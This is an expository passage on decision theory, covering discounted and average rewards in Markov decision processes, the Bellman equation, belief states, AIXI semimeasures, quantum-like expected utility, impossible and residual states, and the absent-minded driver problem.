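To give a policy a value, we need both the probability law over histories and a way to turn an infinite sequence of rewards into one number.

**Discounted rewards.** If every reward is between −M and M, the discounted total lies between −M/(1 − β) and M/(1 − β) in every outcome, so its expectation exists. Discounting isn't enough if rewards grow too fast. For example, if the reward on day n is (−1.2)ⁿ and β is 0.9, the discounted rewards grow in size and their sum doesn't converge.

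We can also interpret β as a chance of survival. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a discount factor has the same effect as a higher probability of termination. With β = 0.9 and no other risk of termination, play ends with probability 0.1 each day. If play already ended with probability 0.2 each day, discounting raises that to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

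**Undiscounted rewards of one sign.** If no reward is negative, the running total never decreases, so it has a limit, finite or infinite, in every outcome. The expectation of this limit is the limit of the expected totals over n days, and also the limit of the expected discounted totals as β approaches 1. But this expectation may be useless for comparing policies. An owner who repairs the machine whenever it is worn and one who runs it forever both earn an infinite total, although the first earns about 9.33 a day in the long run and the second earns 5.

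**Undiscounted rewards of both signs.** The running total may have no limit, for instance if rewards of 1 and −1 alternate forever. Even if every total is finite, the expectation may not exist. Suppose a run ends at step n with probability 2⁻ⁿ and then pays (−2)ⁿ. This is the coin-tossing example from the beginning, but with alternating signs. Successive steps contribute −1 and 1 in turn to the expectation, so the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite.

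If we use a limit to handle an infinite horizon, the answer depends on which limit we take. If we stop counting after an odd number of steps, the expected total is −1, and after an even number it is 0. If we discount by a factor β per step, it is −1 + β − β² + β³ − … = −1/(1 + β), which approaches −1/2 as β approaches 1. Someone who could decline to play and receive 0 would be indifferent if they used the even-step total, but would decline if they used either of the others.

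Yu adopts the convention that infinity minus infinity equals infinity. Her problems are about costs, so any policy whose cost would otherwise be undefined counts as infinitely bad. If the same convention were applied to rewards, such a policy would count as infinitely good. Bertsekas and Shreve avoid the question in their finite-horizon model by assuming that the cost of a single stage is bounded either below or above.

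**Long-run averages.** The average reward per day is finite whenever the rewards are bounded, but it may not converge. For example, it doesn't converge if one action always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the agent chooses them in blocks that double in length: a 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on.

| Days so far | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
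| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

The average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, so it has no limit. Under a stationary policy in a finite Markov decision process, the expected running average always converges.

We can instead use the lower limit, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, or the upper limit, the highest such level. Both exist for bounded rewards, but we must specify whether we take the limit before or after the expectation. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent follows the pattern above or the same pattern with 0s and 1s exchanged. The expected reward is 1/2 every day, so the expected average is always 1/2. But in either case the actual average has a lower limit of 1/3 and an upper limit of 2/3. The policy's value is 1/2 if we take the expectation first. If we take the limit first, its value is 1/3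 with the lower limit and 2/3 with the upper limit.

Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, studies several such criteria and proves that near-optimal policies exist for them. The best achievable value can also depend on the criterion. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* cites an example by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states and deterministic transitions. In this example, the best discounted values and the best n-day values, presumably both scaled to a reward per day, approach different limits, and neither limit equals the best long-run average.

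### The Bellman equation has the value on both sides

Suppose the machine's owner always repairs it when it is worn. With V for the expected discounted income, we have

V(good) = 14 + 0.8 × (½V(good) + ½V(worn))

V(worn) = 0 + 0.8 × V(good)

The solution is V(good) = 50 and V(worn) = 40. If the owner instead keeps running a worn machine, the values are 40 and 25.

To find the best policy, we replace the second equation with one that takes the better action:

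V(worn) = max{0.8 × V(good), 5 + 0.8 × V(worn)}

With the values 50 and 40, repairing is worth 40 and running is worth 5 + 32 = 37, so the equation holds and repairing is better. This is the Bellman equation. The general form is

V(s) = supₐ [r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of V at tomorrow's state)]

where the supremum is the maximum or, if there isn't one, the least number that no action exceeds.

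V appears on both sides of the equation, as the value from today on at the left and the value from tomorrow on at the right. No action depends on itself, so the equation is not circular in the way that two agents who copy each other are. It follows from the definition of a policy's value as an expectation over histories, which we gave before writing any equation. Whether the equation also has other solutions is a separate question, and the simplest cases have one state and one action.

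| Reward per day | Discount factor | Equation | Solutions | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | V = 1 + 0.9V | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | V = 1 + V | no finite number | infinity |
| 0 | 1 | V = V | every number | 0 |

In the first case, we can start with any guess, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. A guess of 0 gives 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and a guess of 20 gives 19, 18.1 and 17.29. Each step reduces the distance from 10 by 10%.

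The same argument works for any number of states if the rewards are bounded. Let T be the operation that turns a guess f, which assigns a number to each state, into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Light's proof runs as follows:

1. Let d be the largest difference between two guesses f and g in any state (or the supremum of the differences). For every state and action, replacing g by f changes the expected value tomorrow by at most d, and so changes the right-hand side by at most βd.
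2. This holds for every action, so it also holds for the supremum over actions. Tf and Tg therefore differ by at most βd. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction.
3. If f and g both solve the equation, then Tf = f and Tg = g, so d ≤ βd. Since β is less than 1, d must be 0.
4. Repeated application of T brings successive guesses closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem ensures that they converge to a solution.
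5. This solution is the best achievable value. No policy can do better, and a stationary policy that comes within ε(1 − β) of the supremum in every state comes within ε of the best value overall.

The general theorem also requires T to preserve some suitable form of measurability, which is where Blackwell's example causes trouble.

If we start from a guess of 0, the result after n steps is the best value for a problem that lasts n days. For the machine, the best value over one day is 14 if it starts good and 5 if it starts worn. Over two days, these values are 21.6 and 11.2. Each calculation uses only values from a shorter problem, so the calculation is not circular.

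The proof covers only bounded solutions. Suppose a system moves from state n to state n + 1 every day, with zero reward and a discount factor of 1/2. The value of every state is 0, but the unbounded function V(n) = 2ⁿ also satisfies the equation V(n) = ½V(n + 1).

### Undiscounted problems that end

Without discounting, the contraction argument fails, as the equation V = V shows. It works again if, from every state and under every policy, play reaches a terminal state within N steps with probability at least p > 0. The terminal state has value 0, and no rewards follow it. The probability that play lasts longer than kN steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵏ, and its expected length is at most N/p. If rewards are at most M in absolute value, the expected total reward exists and is at most MN/p in absolute value. N applications of T multiply the distance between two guesses by at most 1 − p, so the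 Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution.

In many problems, some policies never end the process. Suppose an agent can either pay 1 to stop or wait for free. The Bellman equation is V = max{−1, V}, and every number from −1 upwards solves it. If waiting costs 0.1 a day, the equation becomes V = max{−1, V − 0.1}, and −1 is the only finite solution. In finite problems, the Bellman equation generally has only one finite solution if some policy is certain to end the process from every state, and every policy that is not certain to do so has an expected total reward of minus infinity from some state.

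An agent that knows the correct values can still do badly by choosing the action with the highest value at each step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first acts at time t, and nothing if it never acts. Every policy has a value, but none is optimal, because acting one step later always yields more. Until the agent acts, the supremum of the values it can achieve is 1. Waiting preserves this value, while acting yields less than 1, so an agent that always picks the action attaining the maximum in the Bellman equation waits forever and receives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy is to act at time 4, which is worth 0.9³ × 0.75, or about 0.547.

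### When we can't see the state

If the owner can't see whether the machine is worn, he can base his policy on his belief state instead of the machine's condition. The belief state here is the probability that the machine is good. *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes research that grew out of Shiryaev's papers on such problems.

Suppose the owner doesn't see the daily income either, but each day he tests one item that the machine has made. The item is defective with probability 0.1 if the machine is good and 0.4 if it is worn. In the morning he thinks the machine is good with probability 0.8. If he runs it, he updates his belief in two steps:

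1. The item is defective with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. In that case, the probability that the machine was good is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. If the item is sound, it is 0.72/0.84, or about 0.857.
2. A good machine stays good overnight with probability 1/2. Tomorrow's belief is therefore 0.25 after a defective item and about 0.429 after a sound one.

Today's belief and action thus determine the probabilities of tomorrow's beliefs. Tomorrow's belief is 0.25 with probability 0.16 and 0.429 with probability 0.84. Today's belief and action also determine today's expected income, 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 5 = 12.2. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new Markov decision process, and the owner does observe this state. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and the Bellman equation apply to the new process as before.

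Although the machine has only two conditions, the owner's belief state, the probability he assigns to one of them, can be any number from 0 to 1. He has finitely many actions and observations, so he can reach only countably many beliefs from a given starting belief, and no measurability problem arises. One can arise if there is a continuum of possible observations. Bertsekas and Shreve mention, as another weakness of outer integrals, the difficulties they cause when we try to replace the history with a summary such as a belief. Using a belief state also requires the decision-maker to remember what he has observed and done. If several agents have different information, they have no single belief to share.

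### Models whose probabilities add up to less than one

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem requires kernels whose probabilities add up to 1, but some models of an environment don't satisfy this. For example, a model might predict a 0 with probability 0.5 and a 1 with probability 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Mathematicians call the resulting assignment of probabilities to histories a semimeasure.

Wyeth and Hutter study such models because of AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over a very large class of environments that programs can describe, giving more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the agent can't leave them out.

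*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restores an ordinary probability by assigning the missing part to an additional symbol. Wyeth and Hutter prove the corresponding result for whole histories. There is exactly one probability measure on the set of finite and infinite histories under which the missing probability after a history is the probability that the history ends there. Expected utility is then well defined for any bounded, measurable utility function, but we need to assign utilities to finite histories.

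If we interpret the end of a history as death, the natural choice is the sum of the rewards received so far. Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The model is then compatible with every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over these distributions. They express this minimum as a Choquet integral, a form of average that works even if probabilities aren't additive.

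Their "perilous" environment shows how a policy's value depends on whether an ending means death or ignorance. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that play ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If an ending means death, always choosing action 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, since no reward in this environment is lower. This adds 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so the value is 4/3.

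We could also rescale the remaining probabilities at each step so they add up to 1, an approach named after Ray Solomonoff. Play then never ends, and action 2 has a value of 2.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The choice of interpretation therefore determines which policy is better. Under the death interpretation, the ranking also depends on the zero point of the rewards. If we subtract 1 from every reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 0 and always choosing action 2 is worth 1/3, so the order reverses. Under the other two treatments, subtracting 1 lowers both values equally. If all the rewards are negative, death is better than any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter report that *Death and Suicide in Universal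 Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found suicidal behaviour in such agents.

The death and ignorance interpretations agree if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for discounted sums of rewards. They also find that, for suitable utility functions, an algorithm can approximate the worst-case value from below, which isn't generally possible under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

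### When preferences reduce to summed rewards

So far the utility of a history has been a sum or an average of rewards, but some preferences over histories can't be expressed as a sum. A traveller, for example, may value visiting a museum only if he hasn't already visited one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask which preferences can be expressed as sums. They start from the standard axioms for preferences over lotteries, which guarantee a utility for every finite history, and add one of three conditions.

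**Memorylessness** requires that what happened before the present state never affect the comparison between two possible futures. The traveller violates this, unless we include the museums he has seen in the state. Memorylessness holds if and only if each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

for every later history τ. Ordinary discounting is the special case in which m(t) always equals β.

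**Additivity** requires that changing the past in one branch of a lottery also leave the comparison the same. All the multipliers then equal 1, and utility is a plain sum of rewards. To see why, compare two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of τ or nothing, and the second an even chance of nothing or τ, so they are equally good. Put t in front of the first branch of each. The first lottery becomes an even chance of t followed by τ, or nothing, and the second becomes an even chance of t or τ. By additivity, they are still equally good, so r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). If u(τ) isn't 0, m(t) must be 1.

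**Path-obliviousness** requires that the utility of a history depend only on its first and last states, as in chess. If every state can be reached from some common starting state, then each state s has a potential φ(s), and the utility of a history is the potential of its last state minus that of its first.

These theorems concern finite histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite history as the limit of the utilities of its finite beginnings, but this limit may not exist. For example, someone whose preferences satisfy additivity can face rewards that alternate forever between 1 and −1, whose sum has no limit. They therefore assume that all policies have values when they argue that, with memoryless preferences, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. In the proof, they also take for granted that an optimal policy exists, which needs a separate assumption.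 For the agent who receives 1 − 1/t for acting at time t, the rewards are additive and every policy has a value if the state records the time, but there is still no best time to act.

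## States that are not ordinary possible worlds

So far, every state of nature has been a way the world could be, and exactly one of them is true. The statistician Leonard Savage used such states in his 1954 theory of expected utility and defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Eichberger and Pirner (2017), in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*, point out that Savage's states exclude one another and that we can observe afterwards which one was true.

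Other theorists use states that nobody can observe, states that are logically impossible, or a state defined only as "none of the others". An act and a state may then no longer determine an outcome, and the probabilities become harder to interpret.

### Acts that depend on a measurement

Suppose someone judges a fur coat first by its looks and then by the animals' suffering. Thinking about the suffering may unsettle her earlier judgement of the coat's looks. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos, 2017) models such cases with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, because physicists also study objects that change when measured. The paper makes no claim about the physics of the brain.

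Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, in *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory*, start from events instead of states. Events have negations, and we can join them with "and" and "or". But one classical law may fail, which says that "a and (b or c)" is the same event as "(a and b) or (a and c)". A measurement is a list of events in which each event is the negation of all the others joined by "or". An act consists of a measurement and a payoff in utility for each of its results. If the measurement has the possible results a₁, …, aₙ and the act f pays f(aᵢ) after result aᵢ, the value of the act is

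μ(a₁)f(a₁) + … + μ(aₙ)f(aₙ)

where μ is the agent's subjective probability. To derive this formula, Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky assume that every act is exactly as good as some sure payoff, that a sure payoff of 1 has value 1, and that three axioms hold:

- **Monotonicity:** for a given measurement, raising the payoffs never lowers the value.
- **Linearity:** for a given measurement, adding two acts' payoffs adds their values.
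- **Agreement:** replacing a measurement with a finer one doesn't change the value if the payoffs stay the same.

Exactly one μ then fits the agent's values, and μ(a) is the value of a bet that pays 1 if a occurs.

These axioms allow some strange probabilities. Suppose r implies "not l", but the only informative measurements are "r or not r" and "l or not l". The agent may then assign 0.8 to r and 0.7 to l, so that "not l" has probability 0.3, which is lower than the probability of r, even though r implies it. A stronger axiom, dominance, excludes this by comparing acts based on different measurements. If, for each result of one act, every compatible result of a second act yields at least as much, then the second act must be worth at least as much as the first.

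### Two questions in the plane

In two dimensions, we can represent the agent's state as an arrow of length 1. The certain event is the whole plane, the impossible event is the origin, and every other event is a line through the origin, whose negation is the perpendicular line. Joining two different lines with "or" gives the whole plane, and joining them with "and" gives the origin. So if a is a line different from both b and "not b", then "a and (b or not b)" is a, while "(a and b) or (a and not b)" is the impossible event.

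Let question A be whether the coat is attractive, with "yes" along the line at 0° and "no" along the line at 90°. Question B is whether the coat is morally acceptable, with "yes" at 60° and "no" at 150°. The probability of an answer is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrow and that answer's line. After the answer, the arrow lies along that line.

The arrow starts at 0°. If A comes first, the answer is certainly "yes" and the arrow stays at 0°, so the answer to B is "yes" with probability cos²60° = 1/4. If B comes first, the answer moves the arrow to 60° or 150°, and the answer to A is then "yes" with probability 1/4 or 3/4, respectively.

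| Answer to A | Answer to B | Probability if A comes first | Probability if B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| yes | no | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| no | yes | 0 | 3/16 |
| no | no | 0 | 3/16 |

An act that pays 16 if both answers are "yes" has an expected utility of 4 if A comes first and 1 if B comes first. In general, let Pᵢ be the operator that projects the arrow onto the line for answer i to A, and Qⱼ the corresponding operator for answer j to B. Danilov and colleagues represent the pair of answers by PᵢQⱼPᵢ if A comes first, and by QⱼPᵢQⱼ if B does. The two products are equal if the operators commute (PᵢQⱼ = QⱼPᵢ). Here they don't, so the questions are incompatible.

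The probability of "yes" to A is 1 if A is asked first and 10/16 if B is asked first. The questions therefore don't merely reveal existing answers. If they did, one joint table of probabilities would cover both orders, and "yes" to A would be equally likely in each. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) makes the same point about surveys and gives a poll about Clinton and Gore as a well-known example of an order effect. Because order matters, expected utility is defined for a measurement plan, which specifies the questions and their order. As with process matrices, the state gives only the probabilities of the results.

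### Raising a question can change a choice

Suppose the agent can have either a sure 13 or a bet that pays 16 if she answers "yes" to A. If nobody asks B, the bet is worth 16 and she takes it. The bet is worth 4 after she answers "yes" to B and 12 after she answers "no", so whichever answer she gives, she then prefers the sure 13 to the bet she would have chosen beforehand.

Danilov and colleagues call this a failure of recursive dynamic consistency. Her choices are still consistent in a weaker sense. If she knows in advance that B will come first, she values the bet at 10 and already prefers the 13. They prove that her plans and later choices agree in this sense if and only if each answer projects her state as described above. Someone who profits when she takes the 13 only needs to bring up animal suffering first. Danilov and colleagues use such effects to model persuasion.

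### Could ordinary states do the same work?

We could let each ordinary state list the answers she would give under both plans. Each order has four possible pairs of answers, so there are 16 states, and suitable probabilities reproduce both columns of the table. Each plan and state together then determine one outcome again, so the arrow may seem unnecessary. It adds nothing if all the bets concern a single measurement. In an example from Eichberger and Pirner, the agent bets on whether a ball drawn from a hundred numbered balls has an even number, and the quantum formula reduces to an ordinary expectation.

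However, a single arrow determines the probabilities for both orders, while nothing in the list of 16 states connects the two sets of probabilities. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that, in three or more dimensions, we can't label every line "yes" or "no" so that each set of perpendicular axes contains exactly one "yes". An ordinary state would therefore also have to make the answer for a line depend on which other lines belong to the measurement.

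The arrow's predictions can also be wrong. If she has said "yes" to A and we then ask B and then A again, the predicted probability that she changes her answer to A is 6/16, but people often repeat their earlier answer. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) refers to models that use more general measurements to allow for both order effects and repeated answers.

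The probabilities are unique only if we know the agent's preferences over acts for every measurement. Even then, the axioms of Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky don't imply the cos² rule in the plane, because they require only that the probabilities of perpendicular lines add up to 1. If the line at 0° has probability 1, the line at 60° could have any probability. The 2017 theory also allows mixtures of different measurements and makes belief linear across all of them, so the line at 60° must have probability 1/4. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) requires linearity too, but only a partial ordering of measurements, so two measurements can remain unranked and more than one belief may fit the agent's preferences.

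### Logically impossible states

A virtual state exists only in the model, where it lets us write acts as functions from states to outcomes. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) uses such states for people who don't know everything that follows from what they know. In its example, a person can take $100 or a box. The box contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit isn't 1. The box then contains $200 in every logically consistent state, so a model with only consistent states can't explain why anybody would take the $100. To explain that choice, we need an impossible state in which the digit is 1.

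Why not simply add all the impossible states at the start? Lipman gives three reasons:

1. If a person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and each digit could be anything, we need at least 100,000 states where only one is possible. Savage's theory would then require preferences over every function from these states to outcomes, which is a strange demand to make of somebody with limited reasoning ability.
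2. Some of the states would be very peculiar. If a person fails to realise that 200 × 1 = 200, we need a state in which it equals something else.
3. Savage's theory relies on sensible preferences after learning any event. But nobody can be expected to have sensible preferences after learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

Lipman therefore starts from the possible states and the usual acts. He treats each piece of information as a separate item, so two logically equivalent statements can affect a person differently. He works out which further states we need to represent her preferences by looking at how they change with consistent information. For example, taking the $100 shows that she thinks the box may be empty.

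Lipman argues that these states are no more ad hoc than utilities or subjective probabilities, which theorists also derive from preferences. The person doesn't have to calculate with impossible states, so she doesn't need to solve a harder problem than the one she began with. But a representation derived from her preferences can't help her decide about the box if she has no preference yet.

A single choice also does not determine the probability she gives an impossible state. If utility equals money, taking the $100 implies that she thinks the box is empty with probability at least 1/2. If she is risk-averse and has utilities of 0, 0.95 and 1 for $0, $100 and $200, a probability of 0.1 is enough, since the box then has an expected utility of 0.9, less than the 0.95 from the $100. We could tell these explanations apart by observing her choices between ordinary lotteries. In *Logics for Nonomniscient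 Agents*, Lipman notes that none of the many nonstandard logics is obviously the right one for such agents, and he again derives the logic from preferences.

### States built from a language

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts without any assumed states. Agents choose between simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise, buy Google". If an agent's preferences over programs satisfy certain axioms, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers programs with higher expected utility. If the agent doesn't rank every pair of programs, we may need several probability measures or utility functions.

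The main axiom is cancellation. Consider two pairs of programs:

- "umbrella if it rains, otherwise hat" and "hat if it rains, otherwise umbrella";
- "always umbrella" and "always hat".

Each pair supplies one umbrella and one hat, whether it is rainy or dry. If the agent likes the first program of the first pair at least as much as "always umbrella", he must like "always hat" at least as much as the second program of the first pair.

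This approach can represent framing effects. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group was told how many of 100 patients survive each treatment, and another how many die. The numbers were equivalent, so if one group was told that 34 patients are alive five years after surgery, the other was told that 66 have died. But 18% preferred radiation in the first group and 44% in the second. Blume and colleagues treat "34 are alive" and "66 have died" as separate statements, and the constructed states may include one in which only the first is true. To model a person who sees the connection, we add an axiom that links the two statements.

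### What a vague instruction brings about

*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the effects of acts in words too. The act do(φ) makes the statement φ true, but there may be many ways to do this. For example, if a policy-maker raises the minimum wage to $15, businesses may or may not close. For each initial state and each φ, a selection function chooses one state in which φ is true, which we can think of as the closest such state. Agents may have different selection functions, which the paper derives from their preferences.

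Because do(φ) leads from one state to another, we can apply a second act to the result of the first. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) uses this to represent plans with several steps.

Suppose a window is shut and the heating is on. The plan is to make it true that the window is open or the heating is off, and then, if the window is open, to turn off the heating. Under one selection function, the first step turns off the heating, so the second step changes nothing. Under another, the first step opens the window, so the second step turns off the heating. If the final results have utilities of 5 and 8, the plan's value depends on the selection function. If the two selection functions are equally likely, the plan's expected utility is 6.5.

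Bjorndahl and Halpern represent states as trees to include such uncertainty. Two yes-or-no facts give four complete descriptions of the room. The root of each tree is the initial description. Each later step has four branches, one for each description, in a fixed order of closeness, and do(φ) follows the first branch on which φ is true. A state also records what would happen next at points the plan never reaches. In a given state, each plan has exactly one outcome. There are 4 × 4! = 96 trees for one step and 4 × 24⁵ = 31,850,496 for two.

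### Making the values of longer plans agree

For every number k, Bjorndahl and Halpern first find a utility function for plans of at most k steps. These functions rank short plans in the same way but may give them different values. They make the values agree as follows:

1. Rescale every function so that its values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Look at how the successive functions value one-step plans. There are finitely many such values to consider, so some subsequence of the functions converges on all of them. Use the limits.
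3. Within this subsequence, find a further subsequence that also converges for two-step plans. The one-step limits don't change.
4. Continue in this way for plans of every length.

Every plan has finitely many steps, so its expected utility depends only on a finite part of an infinite tree and does not change when we allow longer plans.

The limits still represent the agent's preferences only under a further assumption, although Bjorndahl and Halpern consider this result easy to check. Suppose two one-step plans have utilities of 1 and 2, and the best plan with k steps has utility 2ᵏ. We can divide by 2ᵏ to fit all the utilities between 0 and 1. The two one-step plans then have values of 1/2ᵏ and 2/2ᵏ, which both approach 0 as k grows, so the limit treats the plans as equally good although the agent prefers the second. We must therefore assume that strict preferences don't vanish in the limit.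 The theorem also doesn't cover plans that may never end, such as "do φ until ψ".

The representation isn't unique either. In their proof, Bjorndahl and Halpern give every tree the same probability and choose utilities to fit. A state with probability 0.8 and utility 10 contributes as much to an expectation as one with probability 0.5 and utility 16. If utilities can differ freely between states, we can't infer the agent's beliefs from the probabilities.

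In their 2021 paper, Bjorndahl and Halpern defend representations of this kind as a way to track an agent's choices without copying the agent's thought process. An experimenter can also test the axioms without knowing people's states, by asking them to compare programs. However, Bjorndahl and Halpern admit that cancellation isn't particularly intuitive. In the sequential theory, cancellation also requires agents to treat logically equivalent formulas alike, which excludes some of the mistakes that Lipman's states represent.

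### None of the above

Sometimes the decision-maker suspects that her list of states is incomplete. Savage restricted his theory to "small worlds". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains his distinction with two proverbs. In a small world, you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you can't cross before you come to them. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, study when a person has an adequate small world for a particular decision even though her awareness is still growing.

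We can add a residual state r, meaning "none of the above", but r doesn't determine what any act would lead to. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed putting a probability distribution on the payoffs in such a state, which lets us use their average. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, assume only that these payoffs lie within certain bounds. They also give every state s a degree of membership μ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures how far it belongs in the state space. Unlike probabilities, these degrees needn't add up to 1.

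Suppose a planner compares gradual and fast cuts in emissions under three climate models.

| Model | Degree of membership | Utility of gradual cuts | Utility of fast cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 |

One of Dominitz and Manski's criteria multiplies each utility by the state's degree of membership and adds the results. Gradual cuts score 15.6 and fast cuts score 13. Dividing the degrees by their sum, 2, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing the scores by 2 gives ordinary expected utilities of 7.8 and 6.5. This works whenever the degrees have a finite sum. If infinitely many states each have degree 1, an act worth 1 in every state and an act worth 2 in every state both have an infinite score.

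Now let r have degree 0.5. Gradual cuts lead by 2.6, so fast cuts rank higher only if their advantage in r exceeds 2.6/0.5 = 5.2.

| Possible advantage of fast cuts in r | Better policy |
|---|---|
| from 0 to 4 | gradual cuts |
| from 6 to 20 | fast cuts |
| from 0 to 10 | undetermined |
| anything | undetermined |

Without bounds, even a tiny degree of membership leaves the ranking undetermined. If r had degree 0.001, an advantage above 2,600 would still reverse the ranking. The second row of this table is an example of the precautionary principle, which favours safe options if surprises are likely to be unpleasant.

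The planner can still use minimax regret. For each policy, she finds the largest loss from not having chosen the other, after multiplying each loss by the state's degree of membership. Without r, the largest weighted loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for gradual cuts and 1 × 4 = 4 for fast ones. If the advantage of fast cuts in r can be anything from 0 to 10, the largest weighted loss for gradual cuts rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. Fast cuts are then better by this rule, although the weighted sums don't determine a ranking. Maximin, which picks the act with the best worst case, works badly when extended in a similar way. If all utilities are positive, a state with degree 0 gives every act a weighted utility of 0, so all acts tie.

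### Are degrees of membership just probabilities?

Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that a Bayesian could interpret a degree of membership as the probability that a state is possible, but they want a theory for people who feel unable to form credible probabilities. They mention a study by Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent in which a central bank in 1959 assigns a probability of 0.01 to each of two economic models that nobody had yet developed. Dominitz and Manski think these models belonged in the residual state at the time.

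The proposal changes little for expected utility if the degrees have a finite sum and there is no residual state, because dividing by the sum turns the degrees into probabilities. It matters more for minimax regret, which doesn't average over states.

The weighted sum also depends on how finely we describe the states. Suppose the planner replaces model 3 with four almost identical versions and gives each a degree of 0.4. Gradual cuts now score 18 and fast cuts 21.4, so the ranking reverses even though she has learned nothing about the climate. She could prevent this by dividing the original 0.4 among the four versions, but the degrees would then have to add up as probabilities do. Minimax regret avoids this reversal because the largest weighted losses are still 2 and 4 however many copies of model 3 she includes.

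## When the state depends on the choice itself

A table of acts and states gives each state one probability, which we use for every act. This works only if the act doesn't affect the probabilities. Suppose a shopkeeper can lock his door, which costs him 1, or leave it unlocked. A burglary costs him 20.

| State | Utility of locking | Utility of not locking |
|---|---|---|
| burglary | −21 | −20 |
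| no burglary | −1 | 0 |

If he uses the same probability of burglary for both acts, not locking has the higher expected utility by 1, whatever that probability is. But if the probability of burglary is 0.1 when the door is locked and 0.5 when it isn't, locking has an expected utility of −3 and not locking has one of −10. He can't settle on a single probability of burglary before choosing, because that probability depends on whether he will lock the door.

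To solve this problem, we can either give each act its own probabilities, as we did for Markov decision processes, or describe the states more finely. The finer states are "burglars would come either way" (0.1), "burglars would come only if the door were unlocked" (0.4) and "burglars would never come" (0.5). Their probabilities don't depend on the act, and the expected utilities are again −3 and −10.

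Both remedies require us to know how probable each result is under each act. In some problems, people disagree about these probabilities because the decision-maker does not know which point in his own plan he has reached, or what someone has predicted he will do.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar who is planning his way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (utility 0) and the second leads home (utility 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (utility 1). The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he must follow the same rule at both.

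Let p be the probability that he drives on, with a fresh random draw at each exit. His plan is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always driving on is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0. If he tossed one coin in the bar to choose between these two rules, he would get 1/2 on average, but a fresh toss at each exit gives him 5/4. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a 1957 paper by Isbell, prove that fresh draws can beat every deterministic policy only if a person may face the same information twice in one play of the game.

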